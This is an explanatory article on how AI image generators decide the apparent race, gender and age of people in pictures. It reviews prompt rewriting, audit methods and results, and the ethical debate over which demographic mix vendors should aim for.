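# How AI image generators are steered on the race, gender and age of the people they depict

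## How a short request becomes a picture of a person

An AI image generator turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. Most people use one through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with its image tools, The Next Web reported. A prompt is underspecified if it mentions a person but leaves out most of their characteristics. For example, "a photo of a doctor" gives an occupation and a medium, but not the doctor's gender, race or age. The picture still shows a doctor of some apparent gender, race and age, and if the user sends the same prompt a few hundred times, the pictures settle into a recognisable mix of people. This mix is the system's demographic default. Vendors, the companies that build these systems, often deliberately change the default, which is called steering.

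### From the prompt to the picture

In a commercial product, a request for "a photo of a doctor" usually goes first to a chat model, the language model that handles the conversation. The chat model receives the request along with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the vendor that users normally do not see. Unless it refuses the request, it writes a new, often much longer description and passes that to the image model. This step is called prompt rewriting, and its output is the revised prompt.

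OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes an early version of the arrangement. OpenAI tuned GPT-4, then its main chat model, to add details to vague requests, because detail makes images more compelling. OpenAI also used this step to apply its content rules. For example, GPT-4 removed the names of public figures and gave people specific attributes when the request left them out.

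Some systems rewrite a short request before the image model receives it, and the rewrite can add many details about the people. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected revised prompts from three commercial systems. Google's Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man with short dark hair and a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress, embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL·E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern.

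The image model then produces a picture of a doctor, and an output classifier, a model that checks finished images, can block it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes a set of checks that run before the request reaches the image model. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and images that go in, as well as the resulting picture. The user sees the picture only if it passes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a successor, Images 2.6.

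### Why the doctor always has a gender and an age

A sentence can mention a doctor without giving any other details, but a photograph of the doctor's face needs a colour for every pixel. Viewers will read the resulting face as young or old, male or female, light-skinned or dark-skinned.

When a prompt doesn't specify a person's race, gender or age, the image model sets them by sampling. During training, the model processes a very large number of captioned pictures and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it captures which kinds of picture go with which words. This gives it a probability distribution, in which some pictures are more likely than others for a given prompt. Generating an image means drawing one at random from that distribution. If 80% of the probability for "a photo of a doctor" lies on pictures of men, about 80 of every 100 images will show a man,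 even though the code contains no rule about gender. That figure can differ from the share of men among real doctors, or even among the doctors in the training pictures. Filters, captions and later training all change it. So does guidance, a setting in many systems that makes each picture match the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

How an image is generated depends on the type of model. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random visual noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the text prompt. With the same prompt, different starting noise leads to a different doctor. The image model is a separate program from the chat model and receives only the text that the chat model sends.

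In March 2025 OpenAI moved to an autoregressive model, which its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes as "natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a distribution that depends on the pieces before it, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. An attribute the request leaves unstated therefore still gets a value by chance. Outsiders do not know the details of the system. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a benchmark study of it, sketches several candidate architectures and presents them as speculation.

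With native generation, the vendor no longer has to steer images through a text message to a separate program. According to a commentary in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the most important effect of the switch is that the company can bring images into line with the rest of the model's behaviour training. In practice, the two designs overlap. In OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra calls a separate image model, GPT-Image-2.5, as a tool, so "native" generation can still include the rewriting step.

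### Where a vendor can steer

A vendor can intervene at four points along this path, and a user can see very little of any of them.

| Point | What the vendor changes | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which pictures and captions the model learns from | General descriptions in system cards |
| System prompt | How the chat model rewrites requests | Not the instructions; sometimes the revised prompt |
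| Weights | The distribution itself, through further training | Only the resulting pictures |
| Output checks | Which finished pictures get through | That no picture arrived, but not the blocked picture |

DALL·E 3 gives a plain case of steering by system prompt. In an early trial OpenAI found that the people in its images tended to be white, young and female. It responded by tuning the chat model's instructions so that the rewriting would specify more diverse people. It also tested a second rewriting step by another language model, which scored better on its internal tests, and left that step out at launch because of the trade-offs with speed and user experience. (The wording of such instructions comes later, as does preference training, which changes the weights.)

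Output checks give less precise control over who is depicted. A classifier that examines one picture at a time cannot enforce a proportion across many pictures. It can shift the default mix of people only as a side effect, if it blocks pictures of one group more often than pictures of another.

The revised prompt is the only intermediate output that outsiders can sometimes read. Urman and colleagues report that users typically cannot turn rewriting off, and that vendors show the revised text through their APIs, the interfaces used by developers' programs, but not in their web apps. OpenAI's reference page for its image tool, also titled *Image generation*, confirms that the chat model revises prompts automatically and that developers can read the result in the "revised_prompt" field. Another vendor, xAI, still rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 its system began returning an empty string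 in that field, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out of their audit.

Someone using the ordinary app sees only the words they typed and the picture they got. If they ask for a doctor and get a young man, they cannot tell whether the chat model wrote "a young man" into the prompt or the image model drew one without that instruction.

### Measuring a default

Researchers measure a generator's default by sending the same prompt many times, labeling the apparent gender, race or age of each figure, and reporting the share of each group. They repeat the prompt because one picture is almost no evidence of a default.

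The shares are enough when there are two groups and one prompt. For comparisons across many prompts researchers often add Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set spreads over its categories:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of one group, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose ten pictures of a doctor show eight men and two women. The men contribute 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 and the women 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, so H is 0.72 bits. Five men and five women give 1 bit, the maximum for two groups, and ten men give 0. Eight women and two men would also give 0.72, so entropy has to be reported with the shares to show which group is larger. The maximum rises with the number of groups (seven equal groups give 2.81 bits), so entropy has to be divided by that maximum to give a score from 0 to 1.

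Entropy also depends on whether it is calculated for each prompt separately or for all prompts pooled together. In tests on prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's images were 79% male and 21% female. The formula gives an entropy of 0.74 for those shares, but OpenAI reported 0.27, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. A system that draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman can look perfectly balanced when the prompts are pooled, yet it scores zero on each prompt. OpenAI's third measure is consistent with this explanation, since only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender across 20 attempts.

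Small samples can mislead because a system with an even default will still split ten pictures 8–2 or more unevenly about one time in nine. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 images per prompt from each of two commercial models, which reduces the margin of error on a share to about five percentage points. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 images, has a margin of 9.8 points for each pairing of occupation and model. It labels 16 of the 80 pairings as only indicative because their results fall within 9.8 points of an even split.

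A default also depends on the prompts and the version of the system. OpenAI's 2023 trial of DALL·E 3 produced mostly images of young white women, but in its 2025 test of DALL·E 3 on prompts for individuals, 86% of the people depicted were male. These results are compatible because the trial used whatever users happened to request from an early version, while the test used a fixed list of prompts after OpenAI had changed its prompt rewriting.

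### Reading gender and race off a picture

All of these numbers depend on labels. A generated figure has no gender or race to look up, so researchers record its perceived gender and perceived race, as labeled by a viewer or a program. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) states that nobody can establish identity from appearance alone. In that study, three annotators judged each video, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among the options, and the study used the majority label.

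People agree more often on the gender of a generated figure than on its race. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator, coders agreed on gender every time and on race 68% of the time. Their kappa for race, a score that corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.53. The researchers attributed this to the many ethnically ambiguous figures and dropped race from their analysis. Coders agreed on age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38. Because 88% of the figures were placed in the 20–30 band, coders would usually have agreed whether or not they could tell ages apart.

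Audits of thousands of images mostly use software. Balestri and *Newer Is Not Fairer* both use DeepFace, a face-analysis library trained primarily on real photographs. For the second study, one researcher checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because there was no second reviewer and a sample of 50 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

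In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces from prompts that stated a gender, then ran three classifiers, including DeepFace, to see whether the gender label matched the prompt. Mismatches were substantially more common for women than for men, especially when the prompt included a negative word such as "unhappy" or "untrustworthy". Some of these mismatches may come from the image model, which may not produce a figure that people would see as a woman when prompted for one. But classifiers that mislabel women more often than men can also distort audits. If a classifier labels one woman in ten as a man and never labels a man as a woman, it will measure an evenly split set of pictures as 55% male.

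Classifier error can't explain large gaps, but it may explain small ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 76.4% male figures. For the true share to be half, DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of the women and none of the men, which is hard to believe for ordinary occupational portraits. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about race using total variation distance, the smallest share of labels that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. Across its models, the distance from a global reference population ranged from 0.23 to 0.81. Classifier error cannot plausibly account for a distance of 0.81, but the argument is much weaker at 0.23, given that the human coders of the Sora 2 videos disagreed about race in nearly a third of cases.

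Some researchers measure skin tone instead, which avoids racial categories but makes the results sensitive to lighting. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Balestri corrected for colour casts by using the background of each picture as a reference, but this could not correct for make-up. The models often gave women blush, which was measured as darker skin.

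## Who appears when the prompt does not say

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues published one of the best-known early audits of demographic defaults. They tested DALL·E 2 and the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, and found that pictures of workers followed old stereotypes rather than the current make-up of each occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* recounts that Luccioni and colleagues covered about 150 occupations the same year and found that men and white people dominated the images. The 2026 audits cover newer models and have less uniform results.

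### Four ways to ask for a person

Balestri tested four prompts that specified only a human subject: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". The test used the latest public versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as of 28 January 2026, with default settings. Each model generated 400 images per prompt, for 3,200 in total.

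DeepFace classified 95.9% of Gemini's figures and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 figures as Black or Asian, and 38 of GPT's as Black and 6 as Asian. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's figures, while men made up 70.6% of GPT's.

| Prompt | GPT: men | GPT: entropy (bits) | Gemini: men | Gemini: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.07 | 13.5% | 0.57 |
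| "a person" | 63.7% | 0.94 | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 0.40 | 10.2% | 0.48 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.85 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| All four pooled | 70.6% | 0.87 | 6.3% | 0.34 |

The gender of the people GPT depicts depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. It almost never shows a woman when asked for "a human being", but does nearly three times in four when asked for "someone". These skews partly cancel when the results for all four prompts are pooled, so GPT looks fairly well mixed, with a gender entropy of 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Averaging the entropy of each prompt better reflects what a user sees, because users send one prompt at a time, and it lowers GPT's figure to about 0.57 bits. Gemini's entropy is low and barely changes, from 0.34 bits pooled to 0.29 averaged, because women were a large majority for all four prompts. These figures don't cover race or age.

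It is unclear why "someone" produces women. Balestri suggests that the model learned female associations for the word, which is plausible, but the audit did not test this.

The two models also differed in skin tone, which the label "white" does not show. Balestri sorted skin tones into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun. About nine in ten of GPT's figures fell into the two lightest types. When Gemini was given the prompt "a person", only 28% of its figures did, and more than half fell into the third type. Some of that gap may come from the blush that the models put on women's faces, since Gemini drew many more women than GPT did.

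Both models drew young adults. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people rarely appeared.

### Occupations

*Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium. It used 20 occupations, ten that the paper classes as historically male (such as engineer, surgeon and pilot) and ten as historically female (such as nurse, librarian and florist). Each occupation appeared in five prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and each model generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000 images from open models.

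Men were the majority both overall (76.4%) and in the ten historically female occupations (57.6%). One of those ten, "cleaner", is only 46% female by the study's own reference figure. Without it, the male share in the group would be about 54%, still a narrow majority.

The study then compared the pictures with US labour statistics. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28 in 2.1, 31 in XL and 20 in 3 Medium. Women make up 82% of social workers in the statistics but only 22% in the pictures from version 2.1. They make up 48% of scientists in the statistics but between 1% and 18% in the pictures, depending on the model. The comparison for scientists is rough because the official category runs from physics, where about 20% are women, to psychology, where about 75% are, but every model fell below even the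 physics figure.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), by contrast, found no general exaggeration of real gender imbalances in a comparison with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The study used English and German prompts to generate 21,140 images of 151 occupations with five somewhat older models. Four of the five drew fewer men in technical and engineering jobs than the German workforce contains. One reason may be that the German prompts included explicitly feminine job titles, which would lower the share of men. The occupations also did not exactly match the agency's sectors. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that image generators always exaggerate imbalances.

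BAFIS also reports a surprisingly even gender split in the faces DALL·E 3 generated. In OpenAI's own 2025 test of that model, which used prompts for individuals, 86% of the people depicted were male. The two used different prompts, and BAFIS included requests for groups, which may explain part of the gap.

### How much the wording matters

*Newer Is Not Fairer* measures sensitivity to phrasing as the standard deviation of the male share across its five phrasings of the same occupation. The average rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium. But with only 20 images per phrasing and the level of skew these models show, chance alone would give an average of up to about 9 points. The 9.6 for the oldest model is therefore hardly evidence that wording has an effect, though the 13.3 for the newest probably reflects the wording.

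Other audits suggest that naming an occupation produces more stereotyped images than describing it. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), men appeared in 82.1% of pictures from the image generator Midjourney when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the role, with 67 pictures of each kind. In all five of Klassert and colleagues' models, prompts such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", together with prompts for groups, also gave a more even mix than prompts such as "an accountant".

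### Newer commercial models

*Newer Is Not Fairer* includes one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and only 100 of its pictures, 20 for each of five occupations, all made with a single prompt phrasing. The paper reports that 68.5% of the people in them were men, but its table works out to 70%. For the same five jobs, the open models drew 84.5% men. GPT-image-1's programmers were 80% male, compared with at least 97% for every open model. But its construction workers were all men, and its nurses were 35% male, the same share as in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

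The study understates this difference when it calls it small because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.08. V shrinks when one sample is 20 times the size of the other, and a gap of about 15 points would matter to a user. But the study picked these five occupations because the open models had stereotyped them most, which gives any other model a good chance of looking better. The comparison is therefore mainly a reason to test GPT-image-1 properly.

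Researchers have studied its successors more closely. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university lecture topics and made ten images for each prompt with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two annotators labeled every image.

When GPT Image 2 drew one person, that person was a man in 125 of 134 pictures, or 93%. When it drew several, 240 of 460 people were men, or 52%. Men are about 74% of US bachelor's students in computer science, so the model drew too many men in pictures of one person and too few in pictures of groups. Skin tone followed a similar pattern, with 84% of lone figures light-skinned and most groups mixed. The gap between lone figures and groups was smaller for Imagen 4, which drew men as 76% of lone figures and 64% of people in groups. The study reports that Imagen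 4 also tended to draw groups with mixed skin tones, but according to its table, fewer than half of the people in Imagen 4's group pictures were in mixed groups.

A model's results for an individual prompt could be all one gender. For requests about using AI, all ten lone figures from GPT Image 2 were men and all ten from Imagen 4 were women, so an audit that averaged the two models would have reported an equal split.

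*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for stereotypes beyond occupation. The researchers rewrote sentences from two older collections of stereotypes as scene descriptions that leave the relevant attribute unspecified. An AI judge then rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how closely it matched the stereotype. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) averaged 3.16. When asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four models in the study drew a white couple.

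Dai and colleagues based these averages on only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, in which another model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, had leaned towards the stereotype. The averages show that GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 share many of Qwen-Image's leanings, but they don't measure how often the models stereotype people in general. Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion and professions, and there is no way to know how those pictures would have affected its score.

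The same Google model did comparatively well in *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on scenes such as a car accident or a fall on a subway platform. The researchers labeled the person in danger and the nearest bystander. When the prompt gave no demographic details, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the bystanders were men. Older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of bystanders, and dark-skinned people made up 5% and 6%. Ordinary scenes in matching settings were less skewed on all three attributes, so the emergency itself increased the skew.

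For gender, the study's score for each model is the average distance from an even split. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was about 9 points away, GPT Image 1.5 about 28, and the open model FLUX.1-dev about 45, which is close to showing only one gender. The per-model scores do not show which gender was in the majority. Gemini's lead mostly disappeared on age and skin tone.

These audits already trail the products, since OpenAI's developer guide now describes GPT-Image-2.5.

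### Race, surnames and places

Some generators produce a lower white share than the 96% Balestri measured. The same classifier, DeepFace, labeled 59.1% of the figures in the 8,000 Stable Diffusion images white. The share rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium. Asian figures came second and were most common in technical jobs such as engineer and programmer. Klassert and colleagues found a wider range with English prompts, from 43% white for DALL·E 3 to 91% for Playground v2.5. Switching to German raised the white share in four of their five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where it went from 68% to 97%.

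A prompt can also hint at race without stating it. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. They generated 100 images of each from three models and compared the results with US census data. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the racial labels.

All three models drew too few Black people compared with the census. The gap was widest for Imagen 4 Fast, which produced 172 Black people in the whole experiment. It fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%, and "a person from Baltimore" came out far too white. The models did much better with surnames associated with one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

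Imagen 4 Fast and FLUX schnell over-represented white people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo under-represented them and drew many more Asian figures than would match the US population, including among CEOs and actors. The results for Hispanic people are unreliable because human reviewers often disagreed about that label, both with each other and with the AI classifier, which tended to apply it to figures the reviewers called white.

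Studies differ on which attribute is most skewed. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight models, found the strongest unprompted bias in race and age, whereas in the emergency scenes it was in gender. Age has been studied less than the other two, but results so far consistently show that generated people are seldom old.

### Why the pictures do not reveal the cause

An output audit observes two things, the request and the picture. Between them, as the previous section described, a chat model may rewrite the request before the image model draws anything. The chance of getting a woman is then a sum over all the revised prompts, r, that the chat model might write:

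P(woman | request) = Σ P(r | request) × P(woman | r)

The chat model that rewrites the prompt and the image model that draws the picture both affect who appears, but an audit of the pictures measures only their combined effect. For example, 70% of a system's doctors could be men because the chat model never mentions gender and the image model draws men 70% of the time. The result would also be 70% if the chat model wrote "a male doctor" in 40% of prompts and left gender out of the rest, and the image model drew men for half of those (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Generating more pictures would not distinguish these two systems. That requires reading the revised prompts, as Urman and colleagues did.

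The second factor has several causes. The training pictures, the filters applied to them, the captions and any post-training (further training after the main run) all shape the same set of weights, and the guidance setting can further narrow the range of people shown.

The audit's results don't establish why GPT Image 2 produces lone men but balanced groups. The pattern could come from an instruction telling the chat model to vary the people in a group. It could also come from training data in which photos of teams are mixed and photos of lone programmers are not, or from post-training on the choices of raters who liked mixed groups.

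Open models can partly show where the skew comes from. *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran Stable Diffusion on a local computer, with no chat model to rewrite the prompts, so the male majority it found must come from the models or their settings. Narrowing the cause further would require versions of one model that differ in a single respect, which successive releases do not provide. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with attractiveness, another trait that prompts leave unstated. People rated the faces from all 23 generators the researchers could compare as more attractive than photographs of real people, and the size of the gap changed between releases. But each release had changed the training data, filtering, preference tuning and architecture together, so the researchers could not tell which was responsible.

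Balestri suggests that Gemini's large majority of women may come from a deliberate effort to counter male bias that went too far, and that GPT's male majority may reflect less curated web data. Both ideas are conjectures, since the audit has no evidence on how Google or OpenAI trained or instructed their models. The first also fits the racial results poorly, because a company trying to diversify its pictures would probably have worked on race as well, yet Gemini produced no Black or Asian figures. A female majority can also arise without any such effort, as it did in OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3.

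## Which mix of people a vendor could aim for

Audits measure image generators against different standards, such as an even split, labour statistics or a census. A vendor that steers its system needs a standard too, because "less biased" does not specify how many of the next hundred doctors should be women. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that researchers mostly treat equal shares or real-world shares as fair without explaining why.

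### One hundred doctors

In a 2024 essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Conitzer and Leben set out four options for the mix of people a vendor could aim for. Black people make up about 14% of the US population but only 6% of its doctors, so if a user asks for 100 pictures of doctors, the vendor has to decide how many should show a Black doctor.

| Target | Black doctors in 100 | What the vendor needs to know |
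|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each group | 20 | A list of groups (here, the five races in the US census) |
| Population share | 14 | The make-up of one population |
| Share within the profession | 6 | The make-up of every occupation a user might name |
| No correction | Unknown, perhaps below 6 | Nothing |

The first two targets are nearly the same for gender, because about half of any population is female. They differ for race and any other attribute whose groups are unequal in size.

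Giving every listed group equal probability requires no population statistics and makes each group visible. Conitzer and Leben add that a vendor could defend it as compensation for past unfairness. But it can give 20% of the generated people a characteristic that only 1% of the population has. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) raises a similar problem for transgender people and same-sex couples, whose claim to equal rights does not imply that they should appear in an equal number of pictures. OpenAI once told ChatGPT to give every "descent" equal probability but had dropped the rule by early 2024.

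Matching population share shows the profession as it might look if everyone had the same chance of entering it. In Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, gave a practical reason for correcting defaults. If a bar illustrates a job advert with a generated picture of a bartender, and the generator only draws white men, other people may decide the bar doesn't want them and not apply.

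But 14% is more than twice the real share of Black doctors in the US, so someone who relied on these pictures to learn about American medicine would think Black doctors were far more common than they are. Whether this is deception depends on what a picture is taken to represent. A single picture of a Black doctor is true to life, and only the overall mix can mislead. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. A generator that draws almost only white doctors can therefore make other doctors seem rarer than they are, while one that draws 14% Black doctors can hide a real inequality.

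Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, tested whether stereotyped pictures reinforce stereotypes. In three studies, 1,881 people used a simulated generator and then took a test of how strongly they associated brilliance with one gender. People who saw stereotyped pictures of workers showed no more bias than people who saw only objects such as DVDs. Pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered the bias. The results are stronger evidence that reversing stereotypes helps than that leaving them in place does harm, although bias was already fairly high among people who saw only objects. The test also didn't measure whether anyone would later hire or apply for jobs differently. Reversing a stereotype goes further than an even split, and fewer than 5% of participants preferred the reversed pictures.

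Matching the profession is the most accurate of the four targets, and it is close to what many users want. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men in six categories of people, including CEOs, nurses, thieves and terrorists. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of ten people from one category, with anywhere from zero to ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate. In every category, the average choice differed from an even split in the direction of the mix participants believed was real. In three categories, the average choice did not differ significantly from the average belief. Sim and colleagues found less agreement, with most participants split between preferring an accurate mix and preferring a more balanced one.

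The Richter study covered only gender, and its participants matched the pictures to their own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a vendor applied the same rule to race, it would have to set the racial mix for "a thief" from arrest or conviction figures, which depend partly on whom the police stop. Richter and colleagues say that users' preferences do not determine what is ethically right.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, reject accuracy as the goal. They discuss Safiya Noble's earlier finding that commercial image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. Those results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but Engelmann and Susser argue that they still helped tie women to lower-status work. They would instead judge pictures by whether they help or hinder people in taking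 part in society as equals, a standard taken from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. They accept that idealised pictures may make a system less reliable and less trusted, and that no formula can determine the right balance. This is a serious objection to the figure of 6, but it does not give a vendor another number.

Whatever target it chooses, a vendor also has to decide how far the results can be from it. Smith and colleagues found that few studies set such a limit. If a system picks each doctor's race at random, with a 14% chance of the doctor being Black, a batch of 100 will usually include 7 to 21 Black doctors. A batch with 17 would therefore fit a target of 14 or of 20.

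### Letting the mix depend on the user or the request

Adobe bases its default mix on the user's country. According to Marketplace, in 2023 its image generator Firefly assigned skin tones at random in proportion to estimates for that country, so about 14% of the doctors it drew for Americans should have been Black. This avoids giving users in Japan or Nigeria an American mix. OpenAI announced a different aim in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* in 2022. It wanted pictures to better reflect the diversity of the world's population. Matching that population exactly would mean showing American users mostly Asian doctors, since about six in ten people live in Asia.

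However, a user's location is a poor guide to the audience for a picture. In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), a post on Adobe's forum, someone in Singapore complained that Firefly defaulted to local ethnicities and had no option for a multi-ethnic group. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025), a white user in Europe, complained of nearly the opposite, that pictures of groups showed mostly people of colour although 99% of this user's customers were white. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly matches people to the user's region, and another European user had not noticed the problem. These complaints show that users want different things from a local default, though two complaints are too few to establish how Firefly behaves.

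A vendor could instead follow the place or period that the prompt implies. Firefly's 2023 method did not, so a request for a 1960s Supreme Court justice could easily produce a woman, although no woman joined the court until the 1980s. Following the prompt would prevent many such historical errors and respect what the user asked for. But the system can misjudge what the prompt implies, as Imagen 4 Fast did when it made "a person from Baltimore" far too white. It also has to separate objectionable bias from what *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls "legitimate forms of cultural specificity". A wedding in Lagos should presumably show mostly Nigerians, but few vendors would want the prompt "a dangerous neighbourhood in Chicago" to determine the race of the people shown.

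A vendor can avoid this guesswork by asking the user. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets users choose an even split, statistics for a country or the world, or their own numbers. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks them up, cites its sources and gives a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and generates pictures in the chosen proportions. In one example, the target for pictures of doctors was 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.

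Asking users which mix they want respects their intent better than any guess, but many people who want one quick picture won't want to answer a question about demographics first, so someone still has to choose a default for them. When Nizam and Davis's system finds no reliable statistics, as for "a happy person", it uses an even split across six skin types unless the user sets something else. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the system doesn't stop a user from choosing a biased target.

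Their system also varies people across a set of pictures, which can show a mix that a single portrait cannot. In a small set, rounding can leave out a group. With four pictures, the doctor target is 2.2 white, 0.8 Asian, 0.2 Black and 0.8 other, which rounds to two, one, none and one, so a user who always asked for four pictures would never see a Black doctor. If the system chose the person in each picture at random, using the same target proportions, about 21% of sets would include at least one Black doctor (1 − 0.942⁴). Varying people across a set also doesn't help when a user wants the same character in every picture.

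The alternative is to vary people within one picture. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a way to change each person separately in scenes of two to four people. This suits users who generate only one group picture, but it can make every small team look mixed, which many real teams are not. It also doesn't change who appears in pictures of one person, where GPT Image 2 was most skewed.

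### Is "no correction" neutral?

Many critics of steering think a vendor should leave the model's output alone. Joondeph, an eye doctor who writes about AI in medicine, argues that trust declines when algorithms show the world as their creators believe it should be. The European Firefly user accused Adobe of adapting to a "woke" spirit. Both complaints reflect a reasonable worry about authority. A company that corrects its pictures chooses a social ideal for a very large number of users, who did not ask for one and often cannot tell that the company has chosen it.

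Some critics of correction are more worried about racism than about political imposition. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) studied DALL·E 2 after OpenAI began adding words such as "black" and "female" to some prompts. They argue that this hid racial injustice instead of confronting it, and that the uncorrected pictures accurately reflected how white Western visual culture has been. Conitzer and Leben mention a related argument that, without such instructions, everyone can see the problems in the data.

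Supporters of correction reply that the data is already skewed and that an uncorrected system will spread the skew further. Some also make a commercial case. In *Building with everyone is just building better*, Adobe presents its work on representation as a way to improve products and reach new customers, and denies that it aims to follow an ideology.

Vendors choose which training pictures to collect and which to remove, so "no correction" is not a neutral option. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified demographic biases. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images, partly to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

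Training can then change the mix again. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* cites a case in which men appeared in 51.4% of the training pictures and 54.2% of the generated ones. Smith and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training set and about 10% of those in the output. Part of that gap may come from wording, since captions often state a person's gender and a request for "an engineer" does not. Even so, an uncorrected model does not necessarily reproduce the mix of people in its training data, let alone the mix in the real world.

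The result is therefore not neutral, but it may be unintended. A vendor that filters out violent pictures and ends up with fewer women has not chosen that outcome in the way that a vendor setting a quota chooses its mix. But once a vendor has measured the skew, releasing the model unchanged is also a decision about who appears. Correcting the skew isn't neutral either, because choosing 20, 14 or 6 means taking a position on what pictures of doctors are for. Critics are right that this choice is political, even if it is a good one.

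Engelmann and Susser want the public to make such decisions, but US law limits how a government could impose what the public decides. Mucher and colleagues warn that a public institution might be compelling speech if it required companies to meet demographic targets, and the Constitution allows that only under strict conditions. They also note that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", though that case was about university admissions.

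### Which groups and attributes count

An equal-probability target depends entirely on which groups are listed. Conitzer and Leben's figure of 20 comes from the five races in the US census, which has long counted people of Arab and Middle Eastern descent as white, over the objections of many of them. If people of Arab and Middle Eastern descent became a sixth group, the target for Black doctors would fall from 20 to about 17, while a target based on population share would stay at 14. The census also treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity separate from race, so a target based on the five races does not determine how many Hispanic doctors should appear.

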